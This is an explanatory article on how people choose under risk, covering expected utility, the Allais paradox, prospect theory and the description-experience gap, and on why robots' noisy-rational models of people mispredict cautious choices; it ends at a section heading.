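# Human choice under risk and its effect on the models robots use to predict and learn from people

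## Choice under risk, and how robots model the people around them

Robots that share a road or a workbench with people have to predict what those people will do next. Roboticists usually give the robot a model of human choice, which is a formula that assigns a probability to each of a person's options. Suppose a robot has to predict whether someone will take a guaranteed $100 or a gamble with an 80% chance of paying $130 and a 20% chance of paying nothing. The gamble pays $104 on average, so the most common formula makes it the more likely choice. However, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) report in *When Humans Aren't Optimal* that people tend to take the $100. A robot that expects the gamble will plan around the wrong action. If it also has to learn what the person wants from their choices, it may infer the wrong goal.

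Both options in this example have known odds, which makes it a choice under risk. In economics, "risky" has a narrower meaning than in ordinary speech and describes an action that can lead to several outcomes whose probabilities the chooser knows or can estimate. Stefánsson, in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, takes roulette as the standard case, since a gambler at a European wheel knows that the ball lands on 5 with probability 1/37. Economists who follow Frank Knight use "uncertainty" for cases like a bet on a football match, where nobody can reliably estimate the chance that a hot-headed midfielder gets a red card. The boundary between risk and uncertainty is not sharp. Stefánsson treats a patient as choosing under risk if an operation has succeeded for 99% of a million similar patients, even though the true chance for this one patient may be unknowable. Most of the risks that matter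 to robots, such as a traffic light about to change, also have probabilities that must be estimated.

### What counts as a good risky choice

The expected reward of an action is the average of its possible rewards, each weighted by its probability. For the gamble that is 0.8 × $130 + 0.2 × $0 = $104. Expected utility is the same average taken over utilities, which are numbers for how much the person prefers each outcome:

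EU = p₁·u(x₁) + p₂·u(x₂) + … + pₙ·u(xₙ)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the outcomes, p₁ to pₙ are their probabilities, and u turns an outcome into a utility. Utility need not be proportional to money. In a 1738 example that appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, Daniel Bernoulli described a lottery ticket with an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing. A rich man may sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for it, while a pauper may not. An extra ducat adds less utility for someone who already has many, so the graph of utility against money flattens as it rises.

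A bend like this is enough to reverse the choice between the $100 and the gamble. If utility is the square root of the dollar amount, the certain $100 has a utility of 10, while the gamble has an expected utility of 0.8 × √130, or about 9.1, equivalent to a certain $83.20. Much gentler curves also reverse the choice. If utility is the dollar amount raised to some positive power, the $100 is the better option for any power below about 0.85. Economists call a person risk-averse in money if they prefer a certain sum to a gamble with the same average payoff, and within expected utility theory only this bend can represent that preference.

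In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern started instead from a person's preferences among gambles and asked what conditions, or axioms, would make those preferences fit the expected utility formula. The person must be able to compare any two gambles (completeness). If they prefer gamble A to B and B to C, they must prefer A to C (transitivity), and they must find some mixture of A and C exactly as good as B (continuity).

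The remaining axiom, independence, has drawn the most criticism. Under this axiom, a person who prefers one option to another should keep that preference when both are mixed with the same chance of the same third option. Mixing a 75% chance of nothing into each side of the earlier choice turns the certain $100 into a 25% chance of $100, and the gamble into a 20% chance of $130. Someone who took the $100 before should now take the 25% chance, but in experiments many people switch to the gamble. The expected utility formula does not allow this switch, because the mixing multiplies the expected utility of both options by 0.25 and adds the same amount to each.

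Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person whose preferences satisfy the axioms behaves as if maximising expected utility for some function u, and that the reverse also holds. Their theorem also gives a way to measure the utility curve. If nothing has a utility of 0 and $130 has a utility of 1, then the utility of $100 is the probability of winning $130 at which the person is indifferent between the gamble and a certain $100. It is 100/130, or about 0.77, for someone who values every dollar equally. It must be higher than 0.8 for anyone who turns down the gamble at that probability, and the square-root curve gives about 0.88.

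A risky choice can therefore face three different standards, which are easy to run together:

- maximise expected reward;
- maximise the expected value of a utility that may curve;
- have preferences that obey the axioms, whatever curve those preferences turn out to imply.

Taking the $100 does not maximise expected reward, but it does maximise expected utility if the person's utility function is suitably curved. It also cannot violate independence by itself, because a violation requires at least two choices that conflict. When Kwon and colleagues call the cautious choice "suboptimal" and attribute it to a cognitive bias, they are judging it by expected reward. That is a fair way to describe what their robot's formula gets wrong, but it gives weaker grounds for calling the person irrational.

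Robotics inherits the expected-reward standard from its usual way of describing a task, the Markov decision process. This consists of the states the world can be in, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting for somewhat less. The $100 question is a Markov decision process with a single step. If the rewards were the person's own utilities, maximising their expected total would not imply any particular attitude to money. But designers commonly write rewards in dollars, points or seconds, and anyone who maximises the expected total of those is neutral towards risk in those units.

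### The noisy-rational model

Nobody picks the best action every time, and a robot that assumed so would have no way to account for a slip. The usual remedy is the noisy-rational model, also known as Boltzmann rationality or the softmax rule. It gives each action a probability that grows exponentially with its expected reward:

P(a) = exp(θ·R(a)) / [sum of exp(θ·R(a′)) over all available actions a′]

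R(a) is the expected reward of action a. The rationality coefficient θ sets how reliably the person picks the better action. At θ = 0 every action is equally likely, and as θ grows without limit, the probability that the person takes the best one approaches 1.

With two options, the formula depends only on the difference in reward. If one option pays $130 for certain and the other pays $100 for certain, the probability of choosing the larger sum is 1/(1 + exp(−30θ)), which is about 65% at θ = 0.02 and about 95% at θ = 0.1. These figures assume that rewards are measured in dollars. If they are measured in cents, θ must be a hundred times smaller to give the same predictions. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, makes the general point that choices reveal only the product of θ and the scale of the rewards, so a value of θ can be called high or low only once the units are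 fixed.

If the 80% gamble replaces the certain $130, the difference falls to $4, and at θ = 0.1 the model gives the gamble a probability of about 60%. A lower θ brings that probability closer to 50% but never below it, so adding noise can't make the $100 the more likely choice.

### Predicting a partner and learning what people want

Prediction is the most direct use. Kwon and colleagues describe an autonomous car waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic while a human driver approaches a yellow light. The car's software computes the driver's expected reward for accelerating and for stopping, and the formula converts these into probabilities. The planner then compares turning with waiting, averaging over the driver's possible actions. Even a 10% chance that the driver accelerates may be reason enough to wait, since a collision is far worse than a few seconds' delay. The planner therefore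 needs probabilities that match how real drivers behave.

The same formula that predicts a person's actions from known rewards can also be used for inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), in which the robot observes the actions and infers the rewards. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave it a probabilistic form, which assigns a probability to each candidate reward function instead of producing a single answer.

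Suppose a robot sees a person walk around a rug instead of straight across it, a case similar to the grid-world example in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020). The robot initially considers it equally likely that the person wants to spare the rug or cares only about distance. The detour is worth 2 points more than the straight path under the rug hypothesis and 1 point less under the distance hypothesis. With θ = 1, the noisy-rational formula gives the detour a probability of 88% under the rug hypothesis and 27% under the distance hypothesis. Bayes' rule multiplies each figure by the hypothesis's starting probability and rescales, which raises the rug hypothesis from 50% to 77%. With θ = 0.1 it rises to only 54%, because a person who chooses almost at random reveals little by choosing. The quality of the inference therefore depends on how accurately the robot's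 model, including θ, links rewards to actions.

Real demonstrations are harder than this, since a person who shows a robot a path has implicitly rejected every other path, and the formula's denominator sums over all of them. Jeon and colleagues note that exact inference is often intractable, so researchers use approximations. They also warn that the robot never observes the set of rejected alternatives and may assume the wrong set.

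Preference learning avoids that danger by showing the person the alternatives. It infers rewards from choices between pairs, for instance two recorded robot movements, and its standard formula is the Bradley–Terry model, after a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

P(person prefers 1 to 2) = exp(θ·r₁) / [exp(θ·r₁) + exp(θ·r₂)]

Here r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of the two items, and the equation is the noisy-rational formula with two options. A learning algorithm adjusts its reward estimates to maximize the probability that the formula assigns to people's actual choices. Developers use the same equation to train language models on human comparisons of answers.

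Jeon and colleagues showed that the same formula can turn a person's act of pushing a robot's arm aside, giving it a spoken instruction or switching it off into evidence about rewards, because each act is a choice of one option over others. Some options, such as a vague instruction, correspond to a spread of possible robot movements. The formula scores such an option by the average reward over the spread, so it treats the person as neutral towards risk in reward, just as it does in the gamble.

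### Why the formula became standard

Much of the model's popularity in robotics comes from its convenience. Kwon and colleagues attribute it to the model's simplicity, and the model needs only one number beyond the rewards. It also copes with imperfect data. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) developed a closely related method and used it to model drivers' routes from 100,000 miles of GPS records. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), most IRL algorithms by then assumed that the person was optimal, Boltzmann-rational or a maximiser of reward plus a bonus for varied behaviour.

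The formula also has a theoretical basis. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed that the relative odds of choosing one option over another should not depend on what other options are available. This condition, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, concerns menus of options and is separate from the independence axiom for gambles. Pitis explains how it leads to the exponential, assuming that the odds of a over b depend only on the difference in their values. The odds of a over b, times the odds of b over c, must equal the odds of a over c. So the function that turns differences into odds must turn sums into products, and the only increasing functions that do so are exponentials. The argument needs at least three options. With two, any increasing function of the difference would satisfy the condition, so the Bradley–Terry form for pairwise comparisons is the modeller's choice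 and does not follow from Luce's principle.

Other assumptions lead to the same formula. One is that a person sees the value of each option with some random error and chooses whichever looks best at that moment. If the errors are independent and follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities are softmax. Another approach assigns a penalty to gathering information about the options. Jeon and colleagues also derive the formula by assuming that a person settles for results that are, on average, within some margin of the best. Softmax probabilities fit this description while assuming as little else as possible, and a wider margin means a lower θ.

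Luce's condition is known to work poorly when some options are near-duplicates. Pitis imagines a language model choosing among eleven equally good answers, ten of which are paraphrases of one another. The formula gives the paraphrases a combined probability of about 91% and the distinct answer about 9%, although there are only two different answers.

None of these arguments supports the way the model handles risk, because they all concern how a person picks among actions that already have values, not how the person values a gamble. Pitis explicitly separates the two, applying Luce's condition to the agent's own choices and the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms to chance events in the world. Even those axioms allow a curved utility for money. Valuing a gamble at its average payoff in dollars or points is a separate assumption, and whether people behave that way is a question for experiments.

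## How people's choices among gambles depart from expected utility

Experiments on how people's choices among gambles depart from expected utility began in the early 1950s. Some of the choices they found reflect a dislike of risk, which a curved utility for money can explain, such as taking a certain $100 over a gamble that pays $104 on average. But people also make pairs of choices that no utility curve fits, and most of these pairs depart from expected utility in the same direction.

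### The Allais paradox

In 1952 the French economist Maurice Allais put a set of imaginary choices to economists at a conference in Paris, and he published his results the next year. In the usual dollar version, the first choice is between:

- 1A: $1 million for certain;
- 1B: an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing.

The second choice is between:

- 2A: an 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing;
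- 2B: a 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing.

Most people choose 1A and 2B. To see why no utility function fits both choices, write u(0), u(1) and u(5) for the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. Preferring 1A to 1B means that

u(1) > 0.89·u(1) + 0.10·u(5) + 0.01·u(0)

and subtracting 0.89·u(1) from both sides leaves

0.11·u(1) > 0.10·u(5) + 0.01·u(0).

Preferring 2B to 2A means that

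0.10·u(5) + 0.90·u(0) > 0.11·u(1) + 0.89·u(0)

and subtracting 0.89·u(0) from both sides leaves

0.10·u(5) + 0.01·u(0) > 0.11·u(1).

This is the exact opposite of the earlier result. The derivation assumes nothing about the shape of u, so no amount of curvature helps.

The two choices differ only in what an 89% chance shared by both options pays, which is $1 million in the first choice and nothing in the second. Under the independence axiom, a part that both options share should not affect which one a person prefers. Allais thought people's preferences in both choices were reasonable, because a person who passed up a certain million and won nothing would be badly disappointed. His audience dismissed the result as an irregularity.

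Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, found the same pattern among 156 money managers, using a similar problem with payments that depended on the next day's change in the Dow Jones index. One option paid $25,000 regardless of the change. The other paid $25,000 if the change was below 30 points, nothing if it was between 30 and 35, and $75,000 if it was higher. In this problem, 68% of the managers chose the certain payment. The second problem was the same except that both options paid nothing for a change below 30 points, and 77% chose the option that could pay $75,000.

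Of the managers, 53% took the certain payment first and the riskier bet second. The percentages imply that only about 8% made the opposite choices, which also violate independence. If the managers had held consistent preferences and made mistakes equally often in both problems, the two patterns would have been about equally common. Among 98 Stanford students who bet on a football game, the corresponding figures were 46% and about 16%. In a 2005 experiment by John List and Michael Haigh, professional traders violated independence less often than students did.

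### Certainty and the common-ratio effect

The most influential evidence comes from a 1979 paper by Kahneman and Tversky, who asked students and university staff to choose between options involving imaginary sums of money. The amounts were in Israeli pounds, and a typical household's monthly income was roughly 3,000. Only 20% preferred an 80% chance of 4,000 to a certain 3,000. When Kahneman and Tversky divided both probabilities by four, 65% preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000.

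This is called the common-ratio effect because the ratio of the two probabilities stays the same. It is the same kind of switch as the earlier one from a certain $100 to a 20% chance of $130, and it violates the independence axiom for the same reason.

Kahneman and Tversky attributed the switch to a certainty effect, in which people give extra weight to a guaranteed outcome. Cutting the chance of winning from 100% to 80% therefore reduces an option's appeal more than cutting it from 25% to 20%. But certainty can't be the whole explanation, because preferences also switched between two problems that offered no guaranteed outcome. In one, 86% of people preferred a 90% chance of 3,000 to a 45% chance of 6,000. In the other, 73% preferred a 0.1% chance of 6,000 to a 0.2% chance of 3,000.

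The certain option in Allais's first choice is also the only one that cannot leave the person with nothing. In 2021, Elif Incekara-Hafalir, Eungsik Kim and Jack Stecher separated the effects of these two features by adding a third choice. One option gave an 89% chance of $8 million and an 11% chance of $1 million. The other gave an 89% chance of $8 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Neither was certain, but the first always paid something. The choices of people who had shown the Allais pattern suggested that they were averse to getting nothing, and the researchers found no significant effect of certainty itself. This difference matters for a robot's model of people because few real actions have a guaranteed result, but many have a worst case that a person might want to rule out.

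The way a problem is divided into steps also affects what people choose. Kahneman and Tversky described a game with a 75% chance of ending immediately with no prize. Players who reached the second stage would get their choice of a certain 3,000 or an 80% chance of 4,000, but they had to choose before the game began. The overall chances are 25% for the 3,000 and 20% for the 4,000, the same as in the problem where most people chose the 4,000. Yet 78% chose the 3,000, apparently because they ignored the first stage and treated the 3,000 as certain.

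### The fourfold pattern

People prefer safety in some situations but readily take risks in others, and Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 experiment identified when they do each.

Twenty-five graduate students each took part in three one-hour sessions. On each trial, a computer displayed a gamble beside seven sure amounts, and the student chose between the gamble and each amount. A second set of seven more closely spaced amounts then narrowed the range. The midpoint between the lowest sure amount accepted and the highest rejected gave the gamble's certainty equivalent, the sure amount a person finds exactly as good as the gamble.

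The table gives the median certainty equivalents for four of the gambles. Its last column gives the share of choices that showed the usual attitude across all gambles of the same kind. Chances of 10% or less count as low, and chances of 50% or more count as high.

| Gamble | Average result | Certainty equivalent | Usual attitude | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of winning $100 | win $5 | win $14 | risk-seeking | 78% |
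| 95% chance of winning $100 | win $95 | win $78 | risk-averse | 88% |
| 5% chance of losing $100 | lose $5 | lose $8 | risk-averse | 80% |
| 95% chance of losing $100 | lose $95 | lose $84 | risk-seeking | 87% |

A person with these attitudes will buy both lottery tickets and insurance, and will gamble to escape a loss that is nearly certain. Of the 25 students, 22 showed all four attitudes.

A utility curve with several bends could reproduce the rows for winning $100, but it would fail when the prize changed to $50. On a scale where nothing has utility 0 and $100 has utility 1, the utility of $25 is 0.25, because the students valued a 25% chance of $100 at $25. The utility of $36 is 0.5, because they valued a 50% chance of $100 at $36. The utility of $50 must then be more than 0.5, so a 50% chance of $50 has an expected utility above 0.25 and should be worth more than $25, but the students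 valued it at $21.

Tversky and Kahneman explained the pattern with cumulative prospect theory, in which people value gains and losses from a reference point and give small probabilities too much weight. The theory describes the group better than it describes individual answers. When students valued the same gambles in two sessions, the correlation between the two sets of values averaged only 0.55. Tversky and Kahneman also found no general trait of risk aversion, as a student's caution about likely gains was a poor predictor of their caution about unlikely losses. A robot that learned a single number for a person's caution from their choices about gains could therefore mispredict their choices about losses.

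All the gambles were hypothetical, and each student received a flat $25. Tversky and Kahneman defended this by citing earlier studies in which real payments had made little difference, including one by Colin Camerer with several hundred participants.

### Losses and framing

Each gamble in the table involves only gains or only losses. When a bet includes both, people usually demand a possible gain much larger than the possible loss. The same 25 students stated how much they would have to stand to win on a 50-50 bet to risk a given loss. The median answer was $61 for a loss of $25, $101 for $50, $202 for $100 and $280 for $150.

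Most of these ratios are close to two, which is the usual evidence for loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. A second comparison shows that the effect comes from losses themselves. To accept an even bet in which they could lose $50 instead of $20, the students wanted the winning amount to rise from $50 to $112, which is $62 of extra gain for $30 of extra loss. When Tversky and Kahneman added $70 to every fixed amount, so that the bets contained only gains, the students wanted only $29 more on the higher prize to make up for $30 less on the lower one.

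Later estimates of the ratio are similar on average. In 2024 Alexander Brown and colleagues combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and obtained a mean of just under 2. Critics such as David Gal and Derek Rucker argue that many apparent cases of loss aversion reflect a preference for leaving things as they are, since refusing a bet also means doing nothing. This is a fair objection to the experiments in which people accept or reject one bet, but a weaker one to the $112 result, where both options were bets and neither left things unchanged.

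If people judge results as gains and losses, then describing the same results differently can change their choices. Kahneman and Tversky tested this directly in their 1979 paper. They told one group to imagine they had just received 1,000 pounds, and 84% preferred a certain 500 more to an even chance of 1,000 more. Another group imagined receiving 2,000, and 69% preferred an even chance of losing 1,000 to a certain loss of 500. Both groups had the same choice of final amounts, either 1,500 for certain or an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000.

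Tversky and Kahneman's best-known framing problem involves a disease that threatens 600 lives. When one programme would save 200 people and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, 72% of participants chose the first. A second group read the same options described in terms of deaths. Under the first programme 400 people would die, and under the second there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die. In this group, 78% chose the second programme. Expected utility theory cannot explain this reversal, because it assigns utilities to outcomes regardless of how they are described.

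### Why curvature cannot explain caution over small sums

A square-root utility curve favors a certain $100 over an 80% chance of $130 when it is applied to the winnings alone. But economists usually apply utility to a person's total wealth, which makes a preference for the $100 harder to explain. Someone with $50,000 and a square-root utility for wealth would value the gamble at about $103.99, a cent less than its average payoff, and would turn down the $100.

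Rabin (2000) showed in *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion* that the problem extends beyond square-root utility. Many people would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110. If a person would refuse this bet at any level of wealth, and only because their utility curve flattens as wealth rises, then they must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum, even an infinite one.

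A few lines of arithmetic show why. Let G be the utility that the person would get from winning the first $110. Because they refuse the bet, losing $100 must cost them at least G. They would also refuse it if they were $110 richer, so a second $110 can add no more utility than the last $100 of the first $110. On a flattening curve, that is at most 10/11 of G. A third $110 adds at most 10/11 of what the second added, and so on without end. The total is at most

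G × (1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …) = 11G

so no prize can be worth more than 11G. In the other direction, the same refusals force each further $100 of loss to cost more than the last, and the ten that make up $1,000 cost at least 15G together. Nobody should accept an even chance of losing 15G or gaining 11G.

Expected utility still implies extreme risk aversion when a person refuses a small gamble only within a range of wealth. In Rabin's example, a person turns down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $105 whenever their wealth is below $350,000. At $340,000, this person would have to turn down an even chance of losing $4,000 or winning $635,670.

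The same difficulty appears when people face many bets at once. In 1963 Paul Samuelson described a colleague who would refuse a single bet with an even chance of losing $100 or winning $200. Most people would gladly take a hundred such bets together, since they yield $5,000 on average and have only a 1-in-2,300 chance of losing any money. Yet under expected utility, a person who refuses the single bet over a wide enough range of wealth must also refuse the hundred. Rabin attributes this pattern to loss aversion and a tendency to consider each bet in isolation. A loss-averse person can still accept the hundred together because they are very unlikely to end in a loss.

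Some economists deny that this refutes expected utility. James Cox and Vjollca Sadiraj pointed out that the axioms do not require outcomes to be levels of total wealth. If utility depends on the income from each bet, it can curve sharply over small sums without implying absurd choices over large ones. Rabin's defenders reply that measuring outcomes from the person's current position is already the central idea of prospect theory. Both sides accept that no plausible curve over lifetime wealth produces the caution people show over $100. A designer who fits a utility curve to someone's choices in a small-stakes game therefore can't assume that it describes that person's attitude to the rest of their money.

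### How well the findings replicate

Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 samples were small, between 64 and 141 people per problem, and several famous results in psychology have failed to replicate. Ruggeri et al. (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, repeated the study with 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages. They used 17 of the 20 original problems, leaving out two about holidays and one long question about insurance, and adjusted the sums to local incomes. The money was imaginary, as it was in 1979.

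The results replicated for 94% of the problems. The researchers also tested 13 contrasts between problems, such as the change in choices when both probabilities fall by the same factor, and 12 replicated.

The contrast that failed to replicate was between gains and losses in the choice between a 20% chance of 4,000 and a 25% chance of 3,000. In 1979, 65% chose the 4,000 gamble when the amounts were gains, but only 42% did when they were losses. In the new study, people split almost evenly in both versions, so there was no preference to reverse. The common-ratio effect still appeared because people strongly preferred the 3,000 when it was certain, and dividing both probabilities by four weakened that preference, although the 4,000 gamble did not gain a majority.

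In the country-by-country comparisons, 77% of the effects on single problems were weaker than in the 1979 study, and 81% were statistically significant in the original direction. Ten of the 13 contrasts held in every country. The other three all tested whether risk attitudes reverse between gains and losses, so that reversal is the least secure of the 1979 findings.

Ruggeri et al. also examined the pairs of choices that each person made. About 44% of the pairs were consistent with expected utility, 47% fitted prospect theory but not expected utility, and 9% fitted neither. Departures from expected utility are therefore common, but a robot that always predicted one would often be wrong. The participants had a median age of 29 and two-thirds had been to university, so the results are weaker evidence about older or less educated people.

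### When people learn the odds from experience

Experimenters told people the probabilities in every experiment so far except the bets on the Dow Jones index and the football game. A driver approaching a yellow light isn't told the probabilities and must rely on what happened at earlier lights. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues tested whether people choose differently when they learn from experience instead of being told the probabilities.

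One hundred students at the Technion in Haifa were divided into two groups. The description group read the outcomes and probabilities on a screen. The experience group saw only two buttons, each of which drew a result from one of the gambles. They could press the buttons as often as they liked at no cost, and then chose one gamble to play for real money. Each student answered three of six problems. The table shows how many chose the option with the higher average payoff, with amounts in points worth two cents each.

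| Option with the better average | Other option | Chose better average: description | Chose better average: experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of 4 | certain 3 | 36% | 88% |
| 20% chance of 4 | 25% chance of 3 | 64% | 44% |
| certain loss of 3 | 10% chance of losing 32 | 64% | 28% |
| certain loss of 3 | 80% chance of losing 4 | 28% | 56% |
| 10% chance of 32 | certain 3 | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of 32 | 25% chance of 3 | 64% | 12% |

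The groups differed by 36 percentage points on average, and every difference except the one in the second row was statistically significant. All six differences were in the direction expected if people who learned from experience gave the rare event too little weight. In the third row, for instance, most people who read about the 10% chance of losing 32 avoided it, while most who had sampled it took the risk.

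Averaged over the six problems, the experience group chose the option with the higher average payoff 41% of the time, compared with 51% for the description group. The experience group did better in the first and fourth rows, where the rare event was getting nothing, and worse in the others.

Much of the gap comes from sampling error. The students pressed the buttons a median of 15 times per problem, or about seven times for each option. Someone who draws seven times from a gamble with a 10% chance of 32 has a 48% chance of never seeing the prize, and in this experiment 18 of the 25 students never saw it. Across all the problems, 78% of the students saw the rare event less often than its probability implied. Drawing more times reduces the error but doesn't remove it. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times, about 392 of them will see a 10% event fewer than the expected two times, and about 323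 will see it more than twice.

How often students saw a rare event had a large effect on their choices. When the event was good, students who had seen it less often than expected chose the option containing it 23% of the time, compared with 58% for those who had seen it at least as often as expected.

Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, pooled more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. The gap between choices from description and choices from experience averaged 9.7 percentage points when measured by how often people chose as if they underweighted the rarer event, and 13.4 points when measured by how often their choices matched the predictions of cumulative prospect theory. When people chose between a safe option and a risky one, the gap was about 20 points on either measure. When both options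 were risky, it nearly vanished on the first measure and shrank considerably on the second.

Small samples were the largest cause of the gap. In 36% of the trials in which people chose when to stop sampling, they had never seen at least one of the possible outcomes. But some gap remained even when Wulff and colleagues looked at choices with almost no sampling error, so missed outcomes do not explain all of it.

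Researchers disagree about how much of the description-experience gap remains after accounting for sampling error. In 2006, Craig Fox and Liat Hadar attributed the original result to sampling error. Barron and Ursino argued in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (2013) that people underweight rare events more than sampling error explains. In *The reversed description-experience gap*, Glöckner, Hilbig and colleagues found that the gap changed direction when they controlled for sampling biases. Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of problems. The gap is weakest for choices between two risky options, and two studies, one by Glöckner's group, supplied more than half of those choices in the meta-analysis.

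A more recent experiment removed the search. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, showed 360 Americans either the stated odds or a ready-made list of 20 or 100 past payoffs. Participants chose more like an expected-payoff maximiser when they saw the lists. Since nobody could stop looking too early, this suggests that the format itself matters. However, the experiment used only three basic pairs of gambles, and the results of Hertwig and colleagues show that whether experience seems to help can depend strongly on the choice of problem.

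A robot may need to make opposite corrections depending on how people learned about a risk. People who have read that a crash has a 1% chance may be too cautious, while people who have driven the same road for years without a crash may not be cautious enough.

### Time pressure

Drivers also have to choose quickly, but most of these experiments let people take their time. The evidence on hurried choices is mixed. Martin Kocher, Julius Pahlke and Stefan Trautmann reported in 2013 that time pressure left people's caution about gains unchanged but turned their usual risk-seeking over losses into risk aversion. In 2017 Michael Kirchler and colleagues ran experiments with more than 1,700 participants in three countries, comparing people who had to answer within seven seconds with people who had to wait before answering. Hurried people took more risks over losses and were somewhat more cautious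 about gains, though the result for gains was weaker.

Kirchler's group estimated random error separately from risk attitude and found that hurried choices were noisier than delayed ones. A robot might therefore treat a rushed person as less predictable, but these studies do not establish whether that person will take more or fewer risks when facing a loss.

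## Cumulative prospect theory step by step

Cumulative prospect theory (CPT) captures most of these experimental patterns in one formula, which assigns a number to any option with known outcomes and probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman proposed it in 1992 to describe how people choose, not to advise them. It combines their 1979 prospect theory with a way of weighting probabilities that the economist John Quiggin published in 1982. Some later models predict choices more accurately, but Kwon and colleagues used CPT in their robots.

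### The procedure

1. Pick a reference point, and rewrite each outcome as a gain or a loss from it.
2. Convert each gain or loss into a value.
3. Rank the gains from the largest down, and the losses from the largest down.
4. For each gain, find the probability of doing at least that well. For each loss, find the probability of doing at least that badly. Put these cumulative probabilities through a weighting function.
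5. Subtract each result from the next one in the ranking. The differences are the decision weights.
6. Multiply each value by its decision weight and add up the products.

The usual formula for the second step is

v(x) = x^α for a gain, and v(x) = −λ·(−x)^β for a loss.

The exponents α and β set how quickly people lose sensitivity as amounts grow. With an exponent of 0.88, doubling a gain multiplies its value by only 1.84. The parameter λ measures loss aversion. When λ is 2.25, losing $100 hurts 2.25 times as much as winning $100 pleases.

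The fourth step uses one weighting function for gains and another for losses:

w⁺(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ)

w⁻(p) = p^δ / [p^δ + (1 − p)^δ]^(1/δ)

Both functions leave probabilities of 0 and 1 unchanged, raise small probabilities and lower large ones. A lower γ or δ strengthens both effects. Tversky and Kahneman reasoned that people notice a change in probability most when it is close to impossibility or certainty, so raising a chance from 90% to 100% matters more to them than raising it from 60% to 70%.

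The decision weight π of each outcome is then

π = w⁺(chance of this gain or better) − w⁺(chance of a better gain)

π = w⁻(chance of this loss or worse) − w⁻(chance of a worse loss)

and the value of the whole option is V = π₁·v(x₁) + π₂·v(x₂) + … + πₙ·v(xₙ). This scores one decision at a time, although Brihaye, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-aware Markov Decision Processes Using Cumulative Prospect Theory*, are among those who have extended it to sequences.

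### The $100 and the gamble

Tversky and Kahneman fitted the parameters separately to each of their 25 students. The medians were 0.88 for both α and β, 2.25 for λ, 0.61 for γ and 0.69 for δ. With these figures, and with the person's present position as the reference point, the choice between a certain $100 and an 80% chance of $130 works out as follows:

- v(100) = 100^0.88 ≈ 57.5
- v(130) = 130^0.88 ≈ 72.5
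- w⁺(0.8) = 0.873 / (0.873 + 0.375)^1.64 ≈ 0.607
- V(gamble) = 0.607 × 72.5 ≈ 44.0

The certain $100 has a decision weight of 1, so its total is 57.5. The gamble has the higher expected reward, $104 against $100, but the certain $100 has the higher CPT total, 57.5 against 44.0. Under CPT, the gamble is worth about as much as $74 for certain.

Nearly all of the reversal comes from the probability weighting. With the true probability of 0.8, the gamble would score 58.0, still slightly higher than the other option. With the weighting, the chance of winning $130 would have to rise to about 95% before the two options scored the same.

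The same parameters also predict the common-ratio effect. When both probabilities fall to a quarter, the 25% chance of $100 scores 16.7 and the 20% chance of $130 scores 18.9, so the preference switches. If the amounts are losses, the certain loss of $100 scores −129.5 and the 80% chance of losing $130 scores −109.1, so CPT predicts that people will gamble, although gambling loses $4 more on average.

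CPT can produce the Allais paradox, because raising a probability from 99% to 100% adds 0.088 to its weight, about ten times as much as raising it from 10% to 11%. But with these parameters, including a value exponent of 0.88, the $5 million prize is worth so much more than $1 million that CPT predicts people will take the risky option in both choices. The exponent would have to be below about 0.24 to produce the usual pattern.

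### When an option mixes gains and losses

Ranking matters more when an option has several outcomes. In an example from Tversky and Kahneman, someone rolls a die and wins the number of dollars shown if it is even, or pays that amount if it is odd. The table applies the median parameters to this bet.

| Result | Chance of this or more extreme | After weighting | Decision weight | Value | Product |
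|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| win $6 | 1/6 | 0.239 | 0.239 | 4.84 | 1.16 |
| win $4 | 1/3 | 0.336 | 0.097 | 3.39 | 0.33 |
| win $2 | 1/2 | 0.421 | 0.085 | 1.84 | 0.16 |
| lose $1 | 1/2 | 0.454 | 0.105 | −2.25 | −0.24 |
| lose $3 | 1/3 | 0.349 | 0.119 | −5.92 | −0.70 |
| lose $5 | 1/6 | 0.231 | 0.231 | −9.27 | −2.14 |

The bet pays 50 cents on average, but its CPT value is about −1.4, so the model predicts that people will refuse it. Although each result has the same probability, 0.167, the largest win and the largest loss get much more weight than the results in between. CPT exaggerates unlikely outcomes only when they are at the extremes.

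Loss aversion has a large effect here because the bet contains both gains and losses. When every outcome of both options is a loss, λ multiplies both totals equally, so it cannot change which is higher.

### Why the weighting is cumulative

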